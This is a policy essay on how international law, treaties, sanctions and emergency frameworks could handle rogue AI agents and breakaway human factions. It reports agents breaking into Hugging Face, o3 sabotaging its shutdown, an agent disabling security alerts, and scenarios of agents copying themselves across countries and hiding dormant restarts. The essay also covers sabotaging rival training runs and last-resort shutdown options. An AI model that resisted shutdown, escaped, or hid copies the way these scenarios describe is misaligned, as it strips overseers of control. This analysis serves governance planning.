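A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but that the law permits as a way of making that state meet its own obligations. For example, Australia might suspend its trade-agreement promise to give American digital services equal treatment.

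Australia could do this only if the United States was in fact responsible for a wrongful act. If Australia was wrong about that, it would itself be breaking the agreement. It would first have to ask the United States to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response would have to be proportionate, could not use force or violate basic human rights, and would have to end once the United States complied.

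The Medicare breach would justify little under these rules. The agent had left the server long before Australia heard about it, so a countermeasure could only press the United States for reparation or assurances. Suspending a large part of a trade agreement over some program files and a test file would be disproportionate. Australia has easier options that break no obligation, such as refusing to buy OpenAI's services for government departments if its trade agreements allow this.

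*Corfu Channel* also limits what victims can do to help themselves. After the explosions, the British navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent and said it needed the evidence. The court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. Australia would face a similar objection if its intelligence agency broke into OpenAI's servers in the United States to copy the agent's logs.

### The plea of necessity

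Article 25 allows a state to plead necessity even against a state that has done nothing wrong. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

Australia couldn't have used necessity to justify an operation against OpenAI's servers in September. The intrusion had ended, and Services Australia could fix the portal or take it offline. A state can't plead necessity if it has another option, even one that is more expensive or less convenient.

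A plea of necessity would have a better chance while an attack was under way. Suppose an agent running on a server in Virginia is changing drug doses in Australian hospital records. The hospitals can't disconnect the system without stopping treatment, the company isn't answering, and American officials say they need six hours to find the right server. Australian engineers could stop the agent by disabling its account remotely, without affecting anyone else. Patients' lives are an essential interest, and the Australians have tried the obvious alternatives.

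Australia's case would be weaker if it had to shut down the whole data centre, especially if American hospitals also used the centre. It would also be weaker if Australia had ignored repeated warnings about the flaw that let the agent in. Even a successful plea excuses the act only while the danger lasts, and Australia might still have to compensate the server's owner for the damage.

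## Rules for insurgents and rogue states, and how far they carry over

Most treaties bind only the states that join them. Rebel armies usually can't join, and a government that dislikes a treaty can often leave. States have therefore found other ways to restrain such actors, including laws that apply without consent, rewards for stopping, force, and controls on suppliers. AI agents and human splinter groups haven't agreed to international rules either, so some of these methods might work on them.

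### When the laws of war reach a rebel group

All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share an article, known as Common Article 3, that covers armed conflicts within a country. It protects people who are not fighting or have stopped, such as villagers, prisoners and the wounded. It bans murdering or torturing them, taking them hostage and sentencing them without a proper trial. The article binds "each Party to the conflict", including the rebels, according to the text reprinted in the ICRC's *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016).

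Fighting with rebels counts as an armed conflict only if it reaches a certain intensity and the rebels are organised, so a riot or an isolated bombing does not qualify. ILA (2010), a report by the International Law Association, describes organisation as a command structure, training, recruiting ability, communications and logistics. Kleffner (2011), in *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups*, lists other signs of organisation that a UN war crimes tribunal has used, such as disciplinary rules, a headquarters and the ability to negotiate a ceasefire. Courts judge intensity by how long the fighting lasts, what weapons the two sides use and how many people flee.

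Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty, has more detailed rules but a higher threshold. It applies only when the rebels are fighting the government and control enough territory to keep up military operations and apply the Protocol themselves.

No international authority decides when a conflict has crossed these thresholds. *How Is the Term “Armed Conflict” Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the parties have to work it out from the facts. The ICRC also makes its own assessment. It doesn't matter who started the fighting or why. Applying the rules doesn't change the rebels' legal status, so a government can accept that Common Article 3 applies without recognising them.

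Suppose a colonel's brigade mutinies, seizes a provincial town and fights the army for two months with AI-guided drones. Common Article 3 would apply, and so would Additional Protocol II if the state had joined it. If three smaller units had mutinied instead and coordinated their attacks, a court might assess their violence together. The ICRC's *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it* (2026) finds this approach in the organisation's latest commentary. But four engineers who keep their log-ins and copy their company's customer database are far below the threshold for armed conflict, and only ordinary law applies to them.

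The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face also fall below the threshold for armed conflict. Some agents refused to join the attack, which suggests that nobody was in command, and the attack involved no armed violence. The ICRC notes that it is legally unsettled whether a cyber operation that only disables computer systems can start an armed conflict, even between two states.

### Why the law binds a group that never agreed

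Lawyers accept that Common Article 3 binds rebels but disagree about why. The reason can matter in practice, because an aid worker who asks a rebel commander to spare his prisoners may have to explain why he should follow rules his enemies wrote. Kleffner examines five explanations.

The most common explanation for why treaties bind rebels who never signed them is that a state can make law for everyone under its authority, including people who are fighting it. This gives rebels the same duties as the government, whether or not they agree to those duties. Rebels are least likely to accept this explanation. In the 1960s, the National Liberation Front in Vietnam said that treaties signed by others did not bind it.

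Another answer starts from the individual fighter. A court can convict her of war crimes even if her group rejects the law, so she has duties of her own. But a duty on each member doesn't automatically become a duty on the group.

The remaining answers are that the group acts like a government, that it has limited legal personality, or that it has consented. The first fits only groups that govern somewhere, and relying on consent would excuse any group that refused.

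A human faction poses little legal difficulty here, because its members are people who stay subject to the law of the country they are in after they break with their employer or commander. None of the five answers works for an AI agent under present law, because software can't commit a war crime or hold legal duties. The proposal for law-following AI would give software some duties, but for now a state can impose them only on the people and companies around the agent.

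### Promises from armed groups

Only states could sign the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although rebels were laying mines too. Since 2000, Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has offered armed groups a substitute called a deed of commitment. A group that signs the mine deed promises to stop using mines and to help destroy its stocks. By January 2019, Geneva Call had worked with more than 120 armed groups and de facto authorities, and more than 60 of them had signed at least one deed. Later deeds cover other subjects, such as preventing starvation.

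The deed requires little from governments. Signing it doesn't affect a group's legal status (Geneva Call, 2023). Geneva Call may publicise whether the group keeps its promise, and bad publicity is the main penalty for breaking it.

Some groups have kept their promises. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed its last 2,485 stockpiled mines in January 2019, bringing the total destroyed to 20,493. Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, conclude from experience with the mine deed that such arrangements can improve compliance with at least some rules. Both authors worked for Geneva Call, whose staff also do much of the monitoring.

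It is harder to tell how much the deeds changed groups' behaviour. A group that no longer needs mines gives up little by signing, and might have stopped using them anyway. According to a study summarised by Peace Science Digest, a weakness of earlier research is that it looks at each side separately, when a group's decision to sign may depend on what its opponent does.

A deed could suit a human faction that cares about its reputation. Suppose the four engineers took a model's parameters because they believed the company was hiding the model's dangers. They might promise not to publish the parameters and let an outside inspector check how they store them. But she could not inspect a copy they had hidden from her.

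An AI agent could make a promise too, but it isn't clear whom the promise would bind. Another copy of the model, or the same agent with its memory erased, might have no record of it. An inspector would learn more by controlling the agent's permissions than by having it sign a promise.

### Amnesty for people who stop

A rebel who expects to spend his life in prison has little reason to surrender. Additional Protocol II therefore requires governments to try to grant the broadest possible amnesty once the fighting ends. The ICRC interprets the amnesty as excluding war crimes.

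Colombia offered an amnesty in its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, a guerrilla army that had fought the state for half a century. It covered rebellion and related offences, while members responsible for the worst crimes could avoid ordinary prison by admitting what they had done. The FARC handed about 9,000 weapons to UN observers. Some units never joined the agreement, and several senior commanders took up arms again in 2019.

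Reintegration programmes give former fighters money and training to help them return to civilian life. Evidence that they work is mixed. Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters in Sierra Leone and found little evidence that those who joined the official programme reintegrated more successfully than those who didn't. Fighters from especially abusive units had the most trouble gaining acceptance at home.

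An amnesty could help to break up a faction inside an AI company. If four engineers had taken a model's parameters, prosecutors could promise not to charge any of them who returned the parameters within a week and named everyone who had received a copy. Each engineer would worry that another would accept first. But returning a hard drive is less conclusive than surrendering a rifle, because the engineer may have kept a copy. The promise should lapse if she is found to have concealed one.

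The nearest equivalent to reintegration for an AI agent, which doesn't need forgiveness, is retraining it and returning it to work with fewer permissions. The company can do that without the agent's agreement once it has regained control.

### Force against a country that won't act

Rebels and terrorists often attack one country from another. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and some governments argue that this right includes using force inside a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop such a group. The legal scholar Deeks writes in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* that a growing number of states hold this view, but that lawyers dispute whether it has become customary law.

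The United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey relied on the "unwilling or unable" test when they bombed the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Critics reply that a few powerful governments can't make a rule for everyone. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (2015) points out that Deeks herself found no cases in which states clearly claimed to follow the test because the law required it, although the United States and Britain endorsed the test afterwards. Deeks also complains in *Unwilling or Unable* that there has been almost no discussion of what the test requires.

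That vagueness would matter a great deal if an attack came from a data centre. Suppose an agent running on a server in Malaysia tampers with railway signals in Thailand, and two trains collide, killing 60 people. The Malaysian police want to help but need two days to get a warrant. Malaysia is clearly willing, but the doctrine doesn't settle whether a two-day delay makes it unable. Thailand would also have to show that an agent acting without anyone's orders can commit an armed attack, even though the doctrine developed around terrorist groups.

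Even if Thailand won both arguments, bombing the data centre would be a poor way to stop the agent. It could kill staff and cut off hospitals that use other servers there, and the agent might already have copied itself elsewhere. In the ICRC's view, quoted in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Commentary of 2016 Article 2 Application of the Convention*, force used without the host government's consent creates an international armed conflict even if it is aimed only at a private group. The bombing would therefore start an armed conflict between Thailand and Malaysia, even though the cloud provider could have closed the agent's account. Disabling the account remotely, under the plea of necessity, would carry much less risk.

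The doctrine makes more sense against an armed human faction. If the mutinous colonel fired drones from a border province that his government had lost, the neighbouring state would know where he was, and destroying the launch site might end the attacks.

### The rogue state label

In the 1990s American officials began to call certain hostile governments "rogue states". In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, listed Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya but called them "backlash states". The State Department switched to "states of concern" in 2000, and George W. Bush's administration returned to "rogue states".

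The label "rogue state" has no legal meaning. Critics objected that Washington applied it selectively and that it lumped together countries that needed different policies. The label also made compromise harder, since a politician who has called a government a rogue will have trouble explaining a deal with it.

Calling an AI agent rogue is easier to justify than calling a state rogue, because an agent has a principal whose limits it can exceed. A state has no principal, so the label usually expresses other governments' disapproval. The objection about compromise doesn't apply to agents either, but it could apply to a human faction that the authorities need to negotiate with.

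Sanctions have had mixed results against these governments. After years of UN sanctions, Libya handed over two suspects in an airliner bombing, and in 2003 it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Eight years later, rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government concluded that Libya had made a mistake by disarming.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only the last day of notice remained. The other members never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council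 imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea continued to build and test weapons.

Isolation has also pushed North Korea towards crime. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the country has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and that an escaped AI could do the same on a larger scale. Like containment, an asset freeze would hinder an agent, in this case by depriving it of money. It would not put pressure on a government or a population, which is how sanctions are supposed to change policy.

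### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a way to restrain states that have not signed any agreement. They expect a state to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a threat to its survival. A rival that kept control of the AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. They therefore expect other states to threaten to disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

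The threats escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or damage its chips. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, missile strikes, and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on the order of these steps so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres to be built far from cities.

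They argue that putting a data centre underground would give little protection. It would take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper on the same idea, adds that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that these conditions may not last. If projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and a crisis would become much more dangerous.

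Another problem is that secret sabotage won't deter a government from trying again if it blames the failed training run on a software bug. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which hides the sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage. The sabotage could also leave a model that works but behaves unpredictably, which would increase the chance of a rogue agent.

MAIM is meant for governments. Hendrycks and colleagues consider terrorists and small pariah states too unpredictable to deter, so they would limit what these groups can do by tracking AI chips, protecting models' parameters from theft, and building safeguards into the models. Chips could report their approximate location and stop working if someone moved them to a forbidden country or let their licence lapse. Against an agent that had already escaped, those controls would be more useful than sabotage,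 since the agent would still need chips to run on.

### An AI treaty that applies to outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would jointly lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

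Article XII deals with anyone who tries to build superintelligence anyway, including states outside the agreement. If there is credible evidence of such an attempt, a member may take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, so except in emergencies the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and a council reviews each action afterwards.

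Members can accept such terms for themselves, but a treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't joined. The draft relies on the right of self-defence to get round this, which is a weak basis because a country training a model has not attacked anyone. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run may be years from causing harm, if it ever does. The Security Council could authorise force, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it, as could the two leading members. Scher and colleagues cite American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but the fact that states carry out such attacks doesn't show that the law allows them.

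The draft's rules on leaving take more account of North Korea's example. A member must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. But a government determined to build superintelligence could keep its chips anyway, as North Korea kept its reactor.

Scher and colleagues mention an alternative that depends less on obedience, in which chips would need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Those countries could then disable the clusters of a member that left. They could also stop a faction that seized a data centre or an agent that rented one. However, any country able to withhold approval could use that power for blackmail.

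*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty would probably not need much enforcement, because fear of conflict might be enough once leaders understood how dangerous a race was for all of them. This could be true of governments that expect to survive by cooperating, but it gives little reason to expect restraint from a faction that thinks it has nothing to lose.

### Making cooperation pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also worked on the A-corp proposal, argue for giving AI systems a reason to keep the peace. They consider future AIs that are at least as capable as people and have goals their owners don't share. The owner of such an AI will want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI will want to prevent this. They model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disable the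 other permanently, or leaves the other alone. Each cell of the payoff table gives the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000.

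Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. Promising never to switch it off doesn't work well either, because humans couldn't make that promise credible as AI grew more powerful, and humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing power that it could use as it likes. Both sides gain from each trade, and an attack would end all future trade.

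Their model can be extended with a simple illustration. Suppose trade is worth T a year to each side, starting now, and p is the probability each year that it continues for another. Peace is then worth 3,000 + T/(1 − p), and it beats a surprise attack worth 5,000 when:

T/(1 − p) > 2,000

If trade is worth 500 a year, p has to be above 75%. An AI that expects its owner to replace it within months may value trade much less. Even when trade is valuable, a side that is convinced the other will attack does better by attacking first, so the two sides also need some reason to trust each other.

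The proposal, like the A-corp, depends on AIs that plan far ahead and want things they can buy, which doesn't describe the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also assumes that neither side can easily win. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs in a wide middle range of ability. They argue that humans could still have something to sell even if AI became better at every task, just as a busy surgeon may pay someone to type her letters. They accept that it might be wise to ban dangerous AIs until someone can make them safe, but doubt that governments could do it.

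Their argument about punishment also explains why amnesties work on people. Someone who expects the harshest punishment whatever he does will stop only if an offer makes stopping better for him than continuing.

### Whether an AI agent can bargain

A bargain needs someone who can agree to it and enforce it. A rebel commander can order a ceasefire and punish fighters who break it, but a group of AI agents may have no commander, and an agreement with one copy may not affect the others. If a single agent controlled the rest through their credentials, investigators could negotiate with it, but taking over those credentials would be more reliable.

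Territory gives rebels and governments something to protect and makes them easier to find. An AI agent runs on servers, but it may be able to leave them in minutes. The chips it needs are a better substitute for territory, because large models can't run just anywhere and the chips usually belong to identifiable companies.

In Palisade's tests, o3 sabotaged its shutdown, which let it finish its task. This doesn't show that it feared punishment or that a threat would make it behave, since an agent could just as easily learn to hide in response to a threat.

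A wish for recognition can lead a rebel group to sign a deed, but AI agents have shown no such wish. They do need banks and cloud providers to accept them as customers, so refusing them service would limit what they can do, whether or not they care.

### Whether a human faction can bargain

The older methods work better on people, but their success depends on what the faction wants. A mutinous colonel may score highly on all four points. He commands his troops, holds a town, risks execution or prison, and wants foreign governments to deal with him. If he takes the capital, he will need loans, trade and a seat at international meetings. The African Union has repeatedly suspended countries after coups for this reason, though several juntas have stayed in power.

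The four engineers have no territory and may have no leader, but there are few enough of them that a prosecutor can bargain with each separately. They live in countries with police and have careers to lose. Whether they want recognition depends on why they took the model. They may want the public's approval if they meant to expose their employer, but they want to stay anonymous if they meant to sell the model.

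A faction that already runs a government is the hardest to deal with. Its members control the police who would arrest them, so the threat of domestic punishment has little effect until they lose power. Foreign pressure may hurt the population more than the faction.

Capable AI could make all human factions less willing to bargain. Rebel commanders often negotiate because their fighters are tired, unpaid or deserting. A commander whose drones need only electricity and spare parts could hold out longer.

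### Policing the people around the actor

Another approach is to target the actor's suppliers instead of bargaining with the actor. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a North Korean ship carrying hidden Scud missiles to Yemen. It had to let the ship go because no law allowed anyone to seize the cargo. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May. Countries that join promise to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. More than 100 countries have endorsed it, but China has not.

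The Proliferation Security Initiative has no treaty or headquarters, which made it quick to set up. It gives countries no new right to board foreign ships, but to get permission faster, the United States has signed agreements with several countries that register many ships. A similar arrangement for AI could let countries stop smuggled chips at a port, but it would not stop someone from sending a model's parameters over the internet, which can be done in hours.

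In April 2004 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 (2004) went much further. The Council used its power to bind every UN member, so no state had to sign anything. As NonPro Archive's *UNSCR 1540* (2004) summarises it, the resolution gives each state three duties concerning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons:

- It must not support non-state actors that try to develop or use them.
- It must pass and enforce laws forbidding non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use them.
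- It must set up controls at home to prevent the weapons from spreading, such as securing dangerous materials and policing exports.

This resolution is the closest existing template for governing rogue agents and splinter groups, because it works without the actor's consent. The actor doesn't need to have a leader to negotiate with, a territory, or any fear or ambition. The resolution places duties on states, which pass them on to people and companies under their control. It also defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That definition covers a government official who secretly sells nerve agent, and it would also cover a military faction.

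A version for AI could oblige every state to refuse help to people who run stolen models. Each state would have to make it a crime to knowingly release an agent without any means of stopping it, and would have to require companies to protect the parameters of their most capable models. Cloud providers would have to know who was renting large numbers of chips. If the four engineers moved their stolen model to a country with no law against it, that country would have to pass one and enforce it. If a rogue agent rented servers there, the authorities would at least have the power to make the provider identify and close the account.

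Resolution 1540 already covers part of the problem. A faction that used AI to design a biological weapon and then tried to make it would break laws that the resolution requires every state to have.

The comparison has limits. Plutonium is rare and has few uses, while businesses everywhere use AI models and chips. An AI resolution would need a line between dangerous systems and ordinary ones, and better training methods would keep making that line outdated. Open-weight models are particularly difficult because a state can't secure parameters that anyone can download.

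Governments would also repeat the objections from 2004. The Acronym Institute records complaints that the Council was acting as a legislature, that the resolution might legitimise some states' possession of the weapons, and that it left out disarmament. Countries without leading AI companies could reasonably ask why they should police their citizens while the United States and China kept building stronger models. A fair resolution would need to impose duties on those two countries' own programmes, but either could veto it.

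The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously after the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. Stimson Center (2024) finds such unity hard to imagine today. More than 180 states have reported on their steps to comply, but the committee that collects the reports can't punish a state that does little. Poorer countries often lack the inspectors and customs officers to enforce the laws they pass.

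States could start without the Council. The countries that host most of the advanced chips and large cloud companies could write the same three duties into their own laws and make them a condition of selling chips elsewhere. That would leave gaps, but an agent or a faction that needed thousands of chips would have few places to get them.

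## Responding to an agent that has spread across borders

If a rogue agent runs from a single cloud account, the provider can stop it by closing that account. An agent with copies in nine countries may hold accounts with dozens of providers, and no single government can order them all to act. A government under attack also has to work out whether the attacker is a runaway agent or another state.

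### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran an exercise to see how senior American officials might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs, each with different participants. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, some with direct experience of the roles they played. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

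In the first half of the exercise, somebody has launched a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The second half is set a week later, when the participants learn that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

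Tracing the attack dominated the discussion because the participants' response, especially towards China, depended on who was behind it. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue agent, they would want China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so misidentifying the attacker could rule out the response it needed.

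Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. The participants also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but didn't know which ones, whether the government could do it, or how much harm it would cause. The possibility of another attack made them favour more aggressive action.

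In two runs the participants disagreed about what to ask of the public and did not settle the question. Some thought civilians could help, perhaps by destroying robots that might be dangerous. Others feared that people would smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

Once they knew agents were responsible, participants in every run wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wished the government had already set up a private line to China for such a crisis. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks they would need.

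The exercise shows how much can depend on tracing, but not how long tracing would take, because the scenario gave players the answer after a week. In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, even though it was running them. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise also couldn't show whether Beijing would believe that the agents were acting alone.

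### Three last resorts

In another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The study assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or probably will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

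The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, creating high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse would reach about 50,000 volts per metre. That would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy the small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, cutting the 500 volts to about 50. Large data centres may have this kind of protection, so the pulse could wreck the power grid that people rely on without destroying the AI's chips.

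Bigger bombs wouldn't help much, because the field stops growing above a certain explosive power. One explosion produces more than 75% of the maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses of unknown length while the atmosphere recovered.

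The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that anyone could meet all these conditions. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there and do far less damage.

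Shutting down the internet would be an attempt to stop the AI's copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer examines three methods.

| Method | How it would work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel routes | Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. The largest providers would all withdraw these announcements at once | Many of the providers are outside the United States, and the AI might find routes through smaller networks |
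| Switch off the domain name system | Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States | Saved records would keep many names working for about a day, and the AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect the hardware | Workers would unplug the exchanges where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans | The world has more than 1,500 exchanges by one count, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links |

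Disconnecting the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But none of the three methods would delete any copies of the AI. The people trying to delete the copies would lose the internet too, as would banks, traffic systems and emergency services. Systems that were cut off might also not receive notice that the AI's credentials had been revoked.

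The remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter/killer might have an advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

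Digital vermin and hunters would both have to break into other people's computers, and either could become a second rogue AI. Digital vermin would need to change themselves to survive, which would make them hard to predict. A built-in off switch would help, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it. Strict limits on a hunter could make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. A hunter could also choose the wrong target, as Claude did in 2026 when it attacked a real company that shared a name with a fictional one.

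Vermeer thinks using specialised AI to hunt down the rogue agent is more likely to work than the other options, but calls it highly speculative. He suggests trying it first, then shutting down the internet, and using nuclear explosions only as a last resort. The order matters because shutting down the internet would also make it harder for the specialised AI to reach the agent's remaining copies.

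The study covers only what one country could do alone, so its pessimistic findings don't apply to a joint response. If nine governments each had the agent's accounts closed in their own data centres, they would do much less damage than one government trying to disable the whole internet. Vermeer draws a similar conclusion and recommends that countries plan together before a crisis. He also argues that the lack of a reliable remedy makes prevention more important.

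### Matching the response to the incident

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes a way to decide how drastic a response should be. It uses the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

If regaining control is impossible, governments have to prevent the loss of control rather than plan a response to it. For example, robots could contain hardware that shuts them down unless people regularly renew its authorisation, and power stations could keep a manual off switch that no hacker can override.

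If regaining control is possible but would require extreme sacrifices, the response depends on the cause. In an adversarial incident, where an AI is deliberately working against human control, responders take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the AI is no longer a threat. An accidental incident, which arises from how systems interact or how much people depend on them, calls for circuit breakers. These are automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too fast.

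The framework also has three classes, which depend on how much infrastructure the response would disrupt.

| Class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disruption to one data centre at most | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, and separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power and joint international action |
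| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and factories, despite catastrophic harm |

Suppose two travel companies and a hotel group, each in a different country, use agents to book and resell rooms. A price change sets off a loop in which the agents book and cancel thousands of rooms a minute, and a Dublin card company's refund system begins to fail. No agent has exceeded its authority, so none is rogue. This is an accidental Class 0 incident, and it may be too mild to meet the framework's definition.

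A circuit breaker at the card company could block the agents' payments once cancellations passed a set rate. If the breaker failed, it should leave the payments blocked. Staff could then change the rule that caused the loop and restart the agents with low spending limits. After watching them for a day, staff could restore the normal limits.

Suppose an agent steals its own model's parameters from the developer and starts copies in rented data centres in nine countries. It causes blackouts by changing the instructions that set how much electricity power stations produce, and it moves whenever a provider closes one of its accounts. This is an adversarial incident, and isolating one data centre won't end it.

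The governments would therefore move to Class 1. They would have providers close all the agent's known accounts in the same hour, refuse large new rentals, and disconnect any data centre where the agent might still be running. If one government took two days to agree, the agent could survive there and spread again. Class 2 would mean cutting the power to whole regions, including their hospitals. Gruetzemacher would reserve that for when humanity is about to lose control of its future. A few blackouts wouldn't justify Class 2, because it would cause a much larger one.

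The governments would also have to look for hidden copies before lifting the restrictions. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that splits its parameters among people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent when governments relax their restrictions. He acknowledges that the restarted agent might be extremely slow. Replacing all the affected equipment would be the surest way to remove the agent, but it would be very expensive.

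The two cases are easy to classify because the causes are known. Real responders may have to act before they know the cause, and the framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify what caused it. OpenAI, for example, couldn't say for certain why one of its agents had switched off security alerts in October 2026. Responders who are unsure should leave a circuit breaker off until they have ruled out an adversary. An attacker could also set off circuit breakers to cause an outage, which is a good reason to limit how much the breakers can shut down automatically.

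### No agreed threshold for an emergency

Gruetzemacher suggests that governments should use a class of measures once the damage from an incident is about as great as the damage the measures would cause. This is simple, but it looks at the wrong damage. A shutdown can't undo harm that has already happened, so what matters is how much more it would prevent. Let D be the further damage the agent would do without the shutdown, q the chance that the shutdown stops it, and K the damage from the shutdown itself. If stopping the agent prevents all of the further damage, the shutdown is worthwhile when:

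qD > K

Suppose cutting a region's power would do $60 billion of damage and have a 30% chance of stopping the agent. The cut would be worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise do more than $200 billion of further damage. It might therefore be justified against an agent that has done only $1 billion of damage, since a total that doubled every day would pass $200 billion in eight days, but not against one that has done $60 billion and run out of targets. Officials would have to guess these numbers in a crisis, and deaths are hard to compare with money, so it would help to agree on some rules beforehand.

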